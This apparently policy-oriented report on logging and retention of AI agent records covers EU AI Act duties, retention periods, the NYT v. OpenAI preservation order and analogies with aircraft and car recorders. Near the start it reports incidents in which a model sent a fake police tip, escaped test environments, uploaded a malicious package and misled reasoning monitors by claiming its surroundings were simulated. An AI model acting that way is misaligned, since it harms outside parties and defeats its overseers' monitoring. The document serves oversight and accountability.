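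A minimum standard should require operators to decide in advance which events need prompt attention and to have software flag them as they occur. A rule that operators must "review" their logs would have changed little here, since Anthropic was reviewing transcripts on an enormous scale for much of the time that the tip went undiscovered. For an agent on the open web, an obvious event to flag is submitting a form to an outside organisation. For the refund agent, it might be any payment larger than the price of the damaged item.

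Anthropic has since moved in this direction. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's newer safeguards blocked every case in the October report when the company tested them. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is a weak guide to how the safeguards will handle new kinds of mistakes.

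The company also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards. They missed the most serious of the break-ins, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitors. At least some alerts should therefore depend only on what the agent did and to whom.

### Who holds which part

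In Philadelphia each side held one record, but the records of a commercial system are usually split among more parties. One example is a hiring system, which the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. A vendor builds it on a laboratory's model, runs it on a cloud company's servers and sells it to an employer. The model's inputs and outputs may be with the laboratory, the server records with the cloud company, the sequence of steps with the vendor, and the final decision on each applicant with the employer.

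Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Each applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control". This limit is reasonable, because a company cannot keep logs it does not have, but the articles still leave gaps. The cloud company is neither provider nor deployer, so neither article binds it. And if a vendor built the system to store every log in the employer's account, the vendor would have no logs to keep.

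Article 21(2) uses the same words to limit what authorities can obtain. The provider of a high-risk system must give a competent authority access to the system's automatic logs on a reasoned request, but only to logs under the provider's control. Deployers have no equivalent duty, though Article 26(12) gives them a general duty to cooperate with authorities. A regulator investigating the hiring system might therefore get the vendor's records under Article 21(2) and ask for the employer's under Article 26(12), but still lack the laboratory's. The Digital Omnibus postponed these provisions along with the logging duty.

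Contracts can close part of the gap. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The vendor could use this agreement to secure copies of the laboratory's records. Getting records is also becoming technically easier. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announces that customers can get traces of their agents' activity in OpenTelemetry, an open format that many monitoring tools can read. A customer that stores those traces with its own logs no longer depends on the laboratory for that part of the record.

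When someone runs an agent on a personal computer, there may be no company to hold a log. Zhang points out that Article 12 assumes a central provider, but this user is provider, deployer and overseer at once. Zhang would give individuals a right to a complete record of what agents do on their machines. The Act does not grant this right, and it exempts people from the deployer's duties when their use is purely personal.

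As a minimum requirement, it would be enough for the parties to name a holder for each part of the record before the system goes into use, and for one of them to be able to assemble the full record for a given case. The deployer is usually best placed to do this because it knows which applicant or customer the case concerns. The authorities' right of access should then cover every holder the parties have named.

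Some parts of the record will be missing anyway, but an investigator can still learn something from the rest. In Tallam's design, each agent in a chain of delegation can pass on only permissions it holds. If the surviving record shows that the refund agent could pay at most €500, no sub-agent acting for it could have paid more, whatever the lost entries contained. Tallam's trial implementation reconstructed the evidence every time, but it covered only the core of the design and did not include a live agent.

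### Objections to outside access

Logs contain confidential information about the operator and other people. The hiring system's log would include applicants' CVs and perhaps their reasons for leaving a job. It would also include the vendor's instructions to the model, which a competitor could copy. Some entries would be dangerous if an attacker obtained them. Anthropic's October report doesn't name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The full transcripts would presumably show how to exploit those weaknesses.

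The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act address part of this. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for their task, must protect trade secrets, and must delete the data once they no longer need them.

Fingerprints allow even narrower disclosure. An auditor who holds only the latest fingerprint learns practically nothing about the contents of the log. With a Merkle tree, the vendor can hand over one applicant's entries, prove that they belong to the original log, and keep everyone else's private. If the system takes a separate fingerprint of each field, the vendor can black out a name without invalidating the proof. The system has to mix a random number into each fingerprint, or an outsider could recover a hidden telephone number by trying every possible one.

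These methods let the operator choose what it hands over. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts, with no apparent intent to hide them. An investigator who may request only particular entries cannot find the ones the operator missed. Serious incidents therefore call for wider access. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets investigators read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with them. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

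The agreement is voluntary, and one company's willingness is weak evidence that others would agree. It still weakens the claim that trade secrets rule out access, because few companies have more valuable secrets than a leading AI laboratory. The privacy objection is harder to answer, because the applicants in a hiring log are not party to any contract that protects the company's secrets. This is a reason to start with the entries for the case in dispute and to widen the search only when those entries, or gaps in them, justify it.

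People outside government who are harmed by an AI system's mistakes are in a weaker position than regulators because Article 21(2) gives them no rights. In the United States, officials said on 9 October that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Such a notice allowed the Philadelphia police to find the fake tip in their own records. To check Anthropic's explanation of why the model sent it, they would also need the part of the transcript in which the model filled out the form.

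## How long logs must be kept

Laws set retention periods for AI records that range from six months to ten years, but most of the long periods apply to documents about a system rather than to the logs it produces.

### The periods in law

| Law | What an organisation must keep | Minimum period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
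| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | 10 years after the system goes on the market | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | 6 months | June 2017 |
| China, labelling measures | Logs about AI content supplied without a visible label | 6 months | September 2025 |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act and its decree | Documents on safety measures for high-impact AI | 5 years | January 2026 |
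| New York, RAISE Act | Information blacked out of published safety documents | 5 years | January 2027 |
| California, employment rules | Data from automated decisions about applicants and employees | 4 years | October 2025 |

Under the EU AI Act, providers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) and deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*) must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. A system whose mistakes take years to show arguably already needs a longer period, but the Act gives no method for calculating it. Neither article states when the six months begin, though the natural reading is that they run separately for each entry, from when the system writes it. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial law requires,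 so a bank's credit-scoring logs may have to be kept for years, as trading records are.

The Digital Omnibus delayed these duties but did not change the retention periods. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists amendments to Articles 17, 25 and 27, but none to Articles 19 and 26, which set those periods. The regulation does let the European Commission limit some duties in Articles 17 to 25 for Annex I systems whose product-safety laws already give equal protection. That range includes the provider's log period but not the deployer's, so a deployer could still have to keep logs for six months after the Commission had relaxed the provider's duty.

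China's two retention periods cover less than they seem to. The Cybersecurity Law applies to network operators in general, whether or not they use AI, and a network log may record that one server contacted another but not why an agent made it do so. The labelling measures let a user ask for AI-generated content without a visible label. The provider may agree if its user agreement sets out the user's obligations and it keeps the relevant logs for at least six months, according to *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). That clause doesn't require a provider that labels everything to keep logs. The six months may come from the Cybersecurity Law, which the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* names as a basis for the measures.

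### Why people confuse log periods with document periods

The word "record" causes much of the confusion about how long logs must be kept. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, headed "Record-keeping", requires that systems can record events "over the lifetime of the system". This means a system must be able to write logs for as long as it exists, but its operators may still delete old ones. The ten-year period in Article 18 is also easy to confuse with the six-month period for logs in Article 19, which directly follows it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* lists what must be kept for ten years. The list includes the technical documentation, the papers on quality management, the decisions of outside assessors and the provider's declaration that the system complies, but not logs.

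Suppose a vendor puts a hiring system on the market on 10 January 2028. The vendor must keep the documentation until January 2038, but it may delete a log entry from 3 March 2028 in early September 2028, unless the system's purpose or another law requires keeping it longer. In 2030 an authority could still read how the system was supposed to rank applicants, but the logs showing how it ranked applicants in 2028 might be gone.

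Korea's five-year retention period also applies to documents, and a company could keep all of them without keeping any logs of what its system did. The law firm Shin & Kim says the period covers documentation that confirms safety and reliability measures for high-impact AI. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists the subjects as risk management, explanation plans, user protection and human oversight. The decree containing these details took effect together with the Act, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

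New York's five-year rule covers even less. A frontier developer that publishes a safety document may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the redacted information for five years. An earlier version of the Act required developers to keep unredacted copies of their safety protocols for as long as the model was in use, plus five years, according to the National Law Review. The amended text from the New York State Legislature dropped that requirement, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows the shorter clause now in the state's code. Older summaries of the Act therefore give the wrong period.

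California's rules on employment records also cover logs. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) extended the retention period for these records from two years to four and added "automated-decision system data" to the list. The term covers any data that goes into or comes out of such a system, including data about individual applicants, and data used to customise the system for a particular employer. Most of a hiring system's log would fit that description. The four years start when the record is made or the personnel action is taken, whichever is later. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives 1 October 2025 as the starting date for the rules.

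The duty applies to employers with at least five employees and to anyone who screens applicants on their behalf. An early draft would also have covered companies that only sell such systems. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025) call the final rules "less burdensome than the original draft" in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*.

California's four-year retention period makes sense because it is about as long as a dispute can take to reach court. A worker there has three years to complain to the Civil Rights Department and, once the department gives permission to sue, another year to do so. In Europe, by contrast, the right to an explanation in Article 86, which Mahale discusses, has no deadline, so an applicant may ask about a decision months after the employer lawfully deleted the log.

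### How long is long enough

A retention period that only just exceeds the detection lag is still too short, because people then need time to work out which records they want and to ask for them:

retention period ≥ detection lag + time to identify and request the records

If an applicant learns after five months that a hiring system may have rejected everyone with a gap in their CV, and needs another six weeks to find out which company holds the log, the request arrives after about 192 days. An employer that keeps logs for 180 days will already have deleted it, even though the applicant learned of the possible problem while the log still existed.

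How many incidents would a given period miss? That depends on how detection lags are distributed, so any calculation needs an assumption. The simplest one is an exponential distribution, in which the same fraction of the still-hidden incidents comes to light in every equal stretch of time. If the median lag is 60 days, half of all incidents remain hidden after 60 days, a quarter after 120 and an eighth after 180. In general:

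share still hidden after t days = 2^(−t / median lag)

| Retention period | Surfaces too late, median lag 60 days | Surfaces too late, median lag 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 71% | 89% |
| 180 days | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1 year | 1.5% | 25% |
| 2 years | 0.02% | 6% |

These figures assume that people request the records as soon as an incident surfaces. If they need 30 days to identify and ask for the records, a 180-day log helps only with incidents that surface within 150 days, and a 30-day log helps with almost none. The share of incidents the 180-day log misses rises from 12.5% to 18% with the shorter median lag, and from 50% to 56% with the longer one.

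The typical time between an AI incident and its discovery is unknown. In Anthropic's own disclosures, the lag was more than two months for the false police tip and about seven months for the break-in that its first search missed. Keeping logs for 30 days would have lost the records of both incidents, and keeping them for 180 days would still have lost those of the break-in. But these lags are a poor guide to what is typical, because the company found the incidents by going back through old transcripts, a method that turns up incidents nobody noticed at the time.

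Computer security has better data on detection times, but the figures differ widely. *M-Trends 2025*, from the security firm Mandiant, reported that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days in the cases the firm investigated in 2024. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* put the average time to identify a breach at 181 days. The two reports cover different incidents, and a few very long delays raise an average much more than a median.

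Because of those long lags, a regulator who knew only the median lag could set a retention period that was far too short. Suppose AI incidents come in two equally common kinds, a conspicuous one with a median lag of a week and an inconspicuous one with a median lag of a year. The median for all incidents would be about 30 days, but 36% would still be hidden after 180 days. If the lags instead followed an exponential distribution with a 30-day median, fewer than 2% would still be hidden by then.

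New York may soon have some of the missing data. The RAISE Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. The report includes the date of the incident, so the time between that date and the filing date is close to the detection lag. From January 2028, the state office that receives the reports must publish aggregated information about them every year, and it could include the lags. However, the Act covers incidents so serious that there may be very few of them, and they may be discovered sooner than a biased hiring decision would be.

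### The case for deleting logs

The calculation above counts only what is lost when a log disappears, but keeping logs also has disadvantages. In Europe, the storage limitation principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep data that identify people only for as long as it needs them for its purpose. AI logs contain a lot of such data, including operators' names and whatever users typed.

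For the first six months, the AI Act and data protection law fit together fairly well. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen notes that companies often struggle to show how long they "need" data, and that the AI Act's six-month minimum gives them a statutory reason to keep logs for that long, unless data protection law provides otherwise. After six months, a company needs its own justification. A documented estimate of how long its system's mistakes take to surface is a much better argument than "we might need it one day".

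Long retention also makes a breach worse. A company that deletes logs on schedule ends up holding its daily volume multiplied by the retention period. Compared with keeping logs for 30 days, keeping them for 180 days means a thief could take six times as much, and keeping them for four years means almost 49 times as much. An agent's log can be especially valuable to a thief because it may contain passwords and documents the agent came across while working.

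Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) expects California's rule to affect records about applicants most, since employers already keep many records about their own staff. Some companies screen tens of thousands of applicants a year. One that screens 20,000 would at any time hold detailed files on about 80,000 applications, mostly from people it never hired. Protecting the files, searching them and answering people who ask for their own data probably each take more work than storing them, since text takes up little space.

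Business customers have another reason to want deletion. A law firm that uses a model to summarise a client's documents does not want copies on the model company's servers. Some AI companies therefore offer zero-retention contracts, under which they keep none of the content after returning an answer. OpenAI's 2025 terms for programmers let it hold inputs and outputs for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, but approved customers could have their content left out of the logs kept for this purpose.

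A zero-retention contract does not by itself break the AI Act's log rules, because these cover only logs under a company's control. However, it means that only the customer can keep a log. An investigator loses little if the customer, such as a law firm, uses its own software to record what the agent did. Otherwise, there may be no record anywhere, and the laboratory cannot check for past misuse either. A minimum standard could accept zero retention at the laboratory if the customer keeps a log for the full period.

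### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A court case in 2025 showed the effects of abruptly replacing log deletion with indefinite retention. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they used its articles without permission to build their models. The Times and other publishers wanted chat logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work, and complained that OpenAI was destroying some of them. When users deleted their chats, OpenAI normally erased them within 30 days. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be among the most likely to delete their chats.

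On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order had no end date and applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as programmers' accounts. It exempted Enterprise and Edu customers and those with a zero-retention contract. Nearly all of the hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT at the time had no connection to the lawsuit in which the order was made.

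OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The company stored the preserved chats separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to see them. In October, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI resumed its normal deletions, but it had to keep the data it had already preserved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

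Wang eventually issued a narrower order, which required OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Stein upheld it in January 2026. The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, so it included none of the new chats that OpenAI had preserved all summer. The publishers could hardly have known in May that they would settle for such a sample, but preserving a random sample and the chats from a few suspicious accounts would have intruded on far fewer people.

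The order also made promises of deletion less reliable, because a company that promises to erase chats within 30 days must stop if a court tells it to. Customers who care about confidentiality therefore have a stronger reason to insist on zero retention, under which the company never stores the chats and has nothing to preserve. Each customer who does so reduces the logs available to safety investigations.

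### What AI companies keep

Retention periods in the companies' 2025 policies varied widely. OpenAI kept a ChatGPT conversation until the user deleted it, and for up to 30 days afterwards. Google kept Gemini app chats for 18 months by default, which users could change, and for up to three years if human reviewers had read them. In August 2025 Anthropic extended its period to five years for consumers who let it train models on their chats, and left it at 30 days for those who refused. If its systems flagged a conversation for breaking its rules, Anthropic could keep the conversation for up to two years and the scores from those safety checks for up to seven.

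These periods serve training, product features and abuse enforcement, and a user's choices can shorten several of them. A retailer whose refund agent runs on one of these models cannot count on the laboratory still having its copy when a customer complains. Anthropic's treatment of flagged chats would suit an accident investigator better, because it bases the period on signs of trouble and keeps the score, a small record, much longer than the conversation.

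### Keeping less for longer

Operators can apply the same idea to the rest of a log by keeping the metadata of each entry longer than its content. In the refund case, the metadata would be the time, the versions of the agent and the policy, the permission, the amount, the approver and the outcome, and the content would be the customer's messages. A year after erasing the conversations, the retailer could use the metadata to find every payment the agent made under the withdrawn policy. Metadata can identify people too, so the GDPR still applies, but a breach would expose much less information.

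The format that Kainan and Hershman propose for coding agents would suit this arrangement, because its signed statement about the finished work contains a fingerprint of the full session log. A company could delete the log, keep the statement, and still check any copy of the log found later against the fingerprint. In support cases, the statement can omit its reference to the log if the log contains another company's product secrets. Kainan and Hershman concede that the signature does not prevent deletion.

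Metadata helps less when the dispute is about a judgement. A record that a hiring system rejected an applicant at 10:14 is not enough to tell whether the system treated the applicant fairly, because that depends on what was in the CV and how the system assessed it.

Sampling can preserve some of that content. Suppose a hiring system assesses 50,000 people, and the employer keeps the complete records of 500 women and 500 men, chosen at random. If the system rejects 70% of the women and 60% of the men, chance would typically shift the gap measured in the sample by about 3 percentage points, so the 10-point gap would still be detectable years later. But the sample would rarely help an individual applicant, whose record would have only a 1 in 50 chance of being in it.

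If a log's full content must be kept, encryption with a split key can limit who reads it. The operator encrypts the log and divides the key among, for example, the employer, an outside auditor and a workers' representative, so that any two of them can open the log together but none can open it alone. One method uses a straight line whose height at position 0 is the key. If the key is 42 and the operator picks a random secret slope of 7, the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 49, 56 and 63, and each holder receives one of these points. Two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the key at position 0. One holder cannot work out the key, because a line through a single point can have any height at position 0. Real systems do the same with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

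Split keys protect against a curious employee and against a thief who breaks into only one of the three organisations. Legal limits on retention still apply, because encrypted personal data remain personal data for as long as somebody can decrypt them. Splitting the key also adds a risk, because nobody can decrypt the log if two holders lose their parts.

The cheapest compromise is a deletion freeze, in which the operator stops deleting the relevant entries as soon as someone suspects an incident. This removes most of the wait between suspicion and a request for the logs, which is the second term in the retention formula. With a 60-day median lag and a 30-day wait for requests, a 180-day log misses 18% of incidents. Freezing the entries on the day the suspicion arises reduces this to 12.5% and requires no extra storage in the vast majority of cases, where nothing went wrong.

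Freezes on deletion already exist in other areas of law. American courts expect a company to stop deleting relevant records once it can foresee a lawsuit, and a California employer that receives notice of a formal discrimination complaint must keep the relevant records until the complaint and any appeals are over. The GDPR allows organisations to keep data they need for legal claims. The AI Act has no equivalent for logs. Under Article 73(6), a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes, but the article does not mention deleting the system's logs.

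A freeze needs limits, or it becomes as broad as the order against OpenAI. It should specify the case, system versions and dates it covers, and end on a set date unless someone justifies an extension. A complaint from an affected person or an alert from the monitoring software should automatically freeze the entries for that case, because the people who would otherwise decide may have made the mistake recorded in the log.

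A freeze cannot restore entries that the operator has already erased, so the ordinary retention period still matters. Six months is a defensible minimum for complete entries while the lags are unknown, provided that operators keep the metadata of an agent's outside actions for longer. Even with a median lag of 180 days, a two-year retention period would miss about 6% of incidents. For decisions that people can challenge, such as hiring and credit, operators should keep the complete entries for as long as the right to challenge lasts.

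## Recorders in aircraft and automated cars

Airliners have had to carry recorders for decades, and a UN regulation has required them in certain automated cars since 2021. Both sets of rules specify exactly what a system must record, whereas the EU AI Act mostly leaves that to providers.

### What a flight data recorder captures

An airliner has two recorders, commonly called black boxes. The flight data recorder stores measurements of the aircraft's movement, controls and systems, and the cockpit voice recorder stores sound.

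The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* lists 91 parameters. Airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88, and Boeing 737s must also record the other three. The parameters include time, altitude, airspeed, hydraulic pressure, cockpit warnings and computer failures. Some are more useful in combination. For example, item 14 is the pilot's input on the rudder pedals and item 17 is the position of the rudder, so an investigator who has both can tell whether the pilot gave a wrong command or the aircraft failed to carry out a right one.

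The list grew because of accidents. In 1987 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, required airlines to fit digital recorders, but these had to store only 6, 11 or 17 parameters, depending on the aircraft's age or design. Two Boeing 737s then crashed, near Colorado Springs in 1991 and near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 157 people. Both had flight data recorders, but neither stored the rudder's position. Investigators asked for recorders to store control inputs and control-surface positions, and the FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) lengthened the list. The investigators eventually concluded that the rudder had probably moved the opposite way from the pilots' command. The three extra items for 737s all concern the system that moves the rudder.

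The US rules also set the range, accuracy and sampling interval for each parameter. The airline must keep the documents needed to convert the stored values into ordinary units, so an investigator can read a recorder from an airline they have never dealt with. Thirty-one of the 88 parameters are compulsory only if the aircraft already has a source for the information. The same approach would suit an AI system's written reasoning, which would have to be logged only if the system already produces it.

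The recorder must hold at least 25 hours of operation. If an accident ends the flight and must be reported immediately, the airline must remove the recorder and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if the authorities ask. The AI Act has no comparable rule against deleting data after an incident.

### From two hours of sound to 25

The cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' conversation, radio calls, alarms and the clicks of switches. Investigators can work out engine speed from the noise. The first compulsory voice recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes of sound, and US rules later required two hours.

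The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) describes the near miss that led investigators to ask for longer cockpit recordings. In July 2017 an Air Canada Airbus was cleared to land at San Francisco but lined up with a taxiway beside the runway. It descended to 100 feet and flew over one aircraft on the taxiway, then a second, before it began to climb. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten the audio. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, still identified several safety problems but had no direct evidence of how the crew had made their decisions.

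In 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour cockpit voice recorders and listed 14 events since 2003 in which the recorder had overwritten the relevant audio. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. In May 2024 Congress required 25-hour recorders on airliners built after 16 May 2025 and, from 2030, on older ones too. The FAA's rule of February 2026 extends the requirement to smaller new aircraft in stages until 2029. International standards and EU rules have required 25-hour recorders on new heavy aircraft since 2021.

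For new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs $25,000 or more, which is partly why the FAA left existing aircraft out of its own rule. AI developers face a similar choice over the random keys that Mahale proposes to log.

Even a 25-hour recording is much shorter than the AI Act's six-month retention period. It is usually enough because an aircraft accident is obvious and the loss of power stops the recorder, which preserves the last hours before the crash. After a near miss, the aircraft flies on and the recorder keeps overwriting older data. The AI incidents at Anthropic were more like near misses than crashes. The false police tip and the break-in that the company's first search missed did not interrupt anything, and nobody noticed them for months. Copying aviation's recording time for AI systems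 would therefore be a mistake.

### Survival, independence and blame

Flight recorders are built to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and a fire at 1,100 °C, and every flight data recorder must have a device to help searchers find it under water. The main dangers to AI logs are deletion and editing, sometimes by the company whose conduct is in question. The closest equivalent of a flight recorder's protective casing is a second copy of the log held by someone else. A hash chain would reveal deletions and edits but could not restore the missing entries.

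The recorder would also be much less useful if only the airline could interpret its data. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, contains the international standards for accident investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains them. Annex 13 requires the investigating authority to be independent and to investigate solely to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. A state may release cockpit recordings for other purposes only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current and future investigations. Release could harm investigations because pilots who fear punishment may say less in the cockpit and to investigators.

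The NTSB is separate from the FAA, so someone other than the airline, the manufacturer or the regulator can report that a recorder missed something important. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, and the FAA issued its final rule on 25-hour recorders more than seven years after the NTSB called for them.

Pilots know that the limits on using recordings to assign blame are incomplete. When the FAA proposed the longer recordings, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns, and some expected crews to censor themselves. The FAA answered that its rules bar it from using the recordings to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's certificate. However, it returns the recorder to the owner after an investigation and has no power over what the owner then does with the data. One pilots' union complained that other countries use recordings in criminal cases, contrary to Annex 13.

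Rules that extend this protection to AI should treat records of a system's actions differently from people's comments. An agent's tool calls are like flight data, and there is little reason to shield them from a court. The notes of an employee who approved a refund are closer to cockpit conversation. If the employer can use every remark against them, employees will probably write less, and investigators will learn less about why the approval went wrong.

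### Automated cars under UN Regulation 157

Automated lane keeping systems drive a car on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. UN Regulation 157 requires every car with such a system to have a "data storage system for automated driving". Governments negotiated the regulation at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and the United Nations (2020) lists it as in force since 22 January 2021.

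This device does not measure the car's movement continuously. It makes an entry when one of 16 kinds of event occurs, and many of these concern who is driving:

- the system switches on or off, with the reason, such as the driver pressing the off switch or taking the wheel;
- the system asks the driver to take over, because of a fault, for example, or an unfastened seat belt;
- the system reduces or ignores something the driver does;
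- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends, or the car begins to bring itself to a stop because the driver has not responded;
- the car detects a collision or a severe failure;
- the car changes lane, although the device has to store some of these entries only if something more serious follows within seconds.

Each entry records the event, the reason if there is one, the date, and the time to within a second. The software version must be identifiable. When several entries have the same timestamp, the data must show their order.

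The 2023 text does not specify how many entries the device must hold or for how long. It leaves rules on access to national law and lets the device overwrite its oldest entries once the memory is full. According to a footnote, the responsible UN working party was considering 2,500 timestamps, to correspond to six months of use, or about 14 a day. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the data it covers to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. These are maximum retention periods, whereas the AI Act's six months is a minimum.

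Under the regulation, the driver cannot switch on the automated system unless the recorder is operational, and if the recorder fails during a journey, the system must immediately prompt the driver to take over. The same arrangement would suit the refund agent, which could pass payments to an employee whenever it cannot write to its log.

### Seconds or months

Many cars also have an older device, the event data recorder, which records crashes in detail. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) limits it to data from just before and during the crash and excludes sound and video. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommendation from the engineering standards body SAE, proposes a similar recorder for automated vehicles, with five seconds of data from before the event. Its drafters found no evidence that a longer recording would change the analysis of any crash.

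| Recorder | What it stores | How far back it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Up to 91 parameters, sampled throughout the flight | 25 hours of operation |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Sound in the cockpit and radio calls | 25 hours on new airliners, 2 hours on many older ones |
| Car event recorder | Detailed measurements around a crash | About 5 seconds before the crash |
| Storage under Regulation 157 | Dated events | Not fixed; the working party considered six months |

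Five seconds of data may be enough to reconstruct how two vehicles collided, but not always to establish who was responsible for driving. Suppose an automated car signals its driver to take over at 14:05:10, but the driver is asleep. Ten seconds later, the earliest time the regulation normally allows, the car begins slowing to a stop, and at 14:05:23 a lorry hits it from behind. The event recorder's data begin at 14:05:18 and show the car braking gently. Only the longer record shows that the system requested a takeover 13 seconds before the crash and that the driver did not respond.

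Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, compare this storage system to an aircraft's black box because it can show whether the automated system was driving and so help to settle who is liable. The car's data may be used in a dispute between a driver, a manufacturer and their insurers, whereas an air accident investigation under Annex 13 is meant to stay out of such disputes.

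### The new UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum approved rules for systems that do all the driving. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) identifies one as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The other is a draft provisionally numbered 185. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that vehicles must have a data storage system whose data are available for oversight.

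According to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months to object to the draft of Regulation 185, which will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do so. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. Each country decides through its own national process whether to adopt the global regulation, and may decline if it gives its reasons, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency.

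The recorder planned for these vehicles combines the two approaches. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends recording dated events and a detailed series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision. An April 2026 correction to the draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. Images matter more when nobody is driving because, as SAE points out, the automated system may then be the only source of information about what happened. The data may be stored outside the vehicle, but UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* recommends making them retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard.

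Some details were still in dispute when the forum voted. *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), an Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo abstract from the same week, describes the necessary image sharpness as unresolved. The carmakers' and suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, object to some of the triggers for lorries and buses. Their *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) argues that sudden braking is an unreliable sign of a crash and would trigger far too many recordings over several months.

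### The "ethical black box"

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the British researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka brought the idea from aviation to robotics. They proposed that robots and autonomous systems should have a device that continuously records sensor data and relevant information about their internal state. The device is "ethical" because it helps investigators find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so helps establish who is accountable, not because it makes moral judgements. Winfield and Jirotka also argued that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it.

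Later work addressed what the 2017 proposal had left open. In 2020 Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues published a draft procedure for investigating accidents with social robots, arguing that a recorder is of little use without an investigator. In 2022 they published a draft open standard for the recorder itself, which covers sensor readings, movements and control decisions. Both are proposals, and robots in general still have no equivalent of the flight recorder rules. Software agents have no joints or wheels to monitor, so formats such as Kainan and Hershman's session log are closer to what is needed for them.

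### How far the comparison holds

An aircraft has one operator at a time and carries its recorders on board, whereas the record of an AI agent's work can be split among several organisations. For example, a company's agent might arrange a business trip by running on a laboratory's model, reading the employer's calendar, buying a ticket from an airline's agent and reserving a room through a booking site. If the traveller arrives a week early, at least four organisations hold part of the record, each with its own clock and reference number. Aviation investigators face a smaller version of this problem when they match the cockpit sound to the flight data, and item 8 on the US list is a signal for aligning the two. Agents need a shared case number that every firm copies into its log. This is technically simple, but no single operator can impose it on the others.

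Deciding what to record is harder for an AI agent than for an aircraft. Engineers can use physics to determine which measurements describe an aircraft's flight, but an agent's whole error may come from one sentence in an email, and nobody can list such sentences in advance. An AI log therefore has to keep the content of the agent's inputs, which makes it far more intrusive than flight data.

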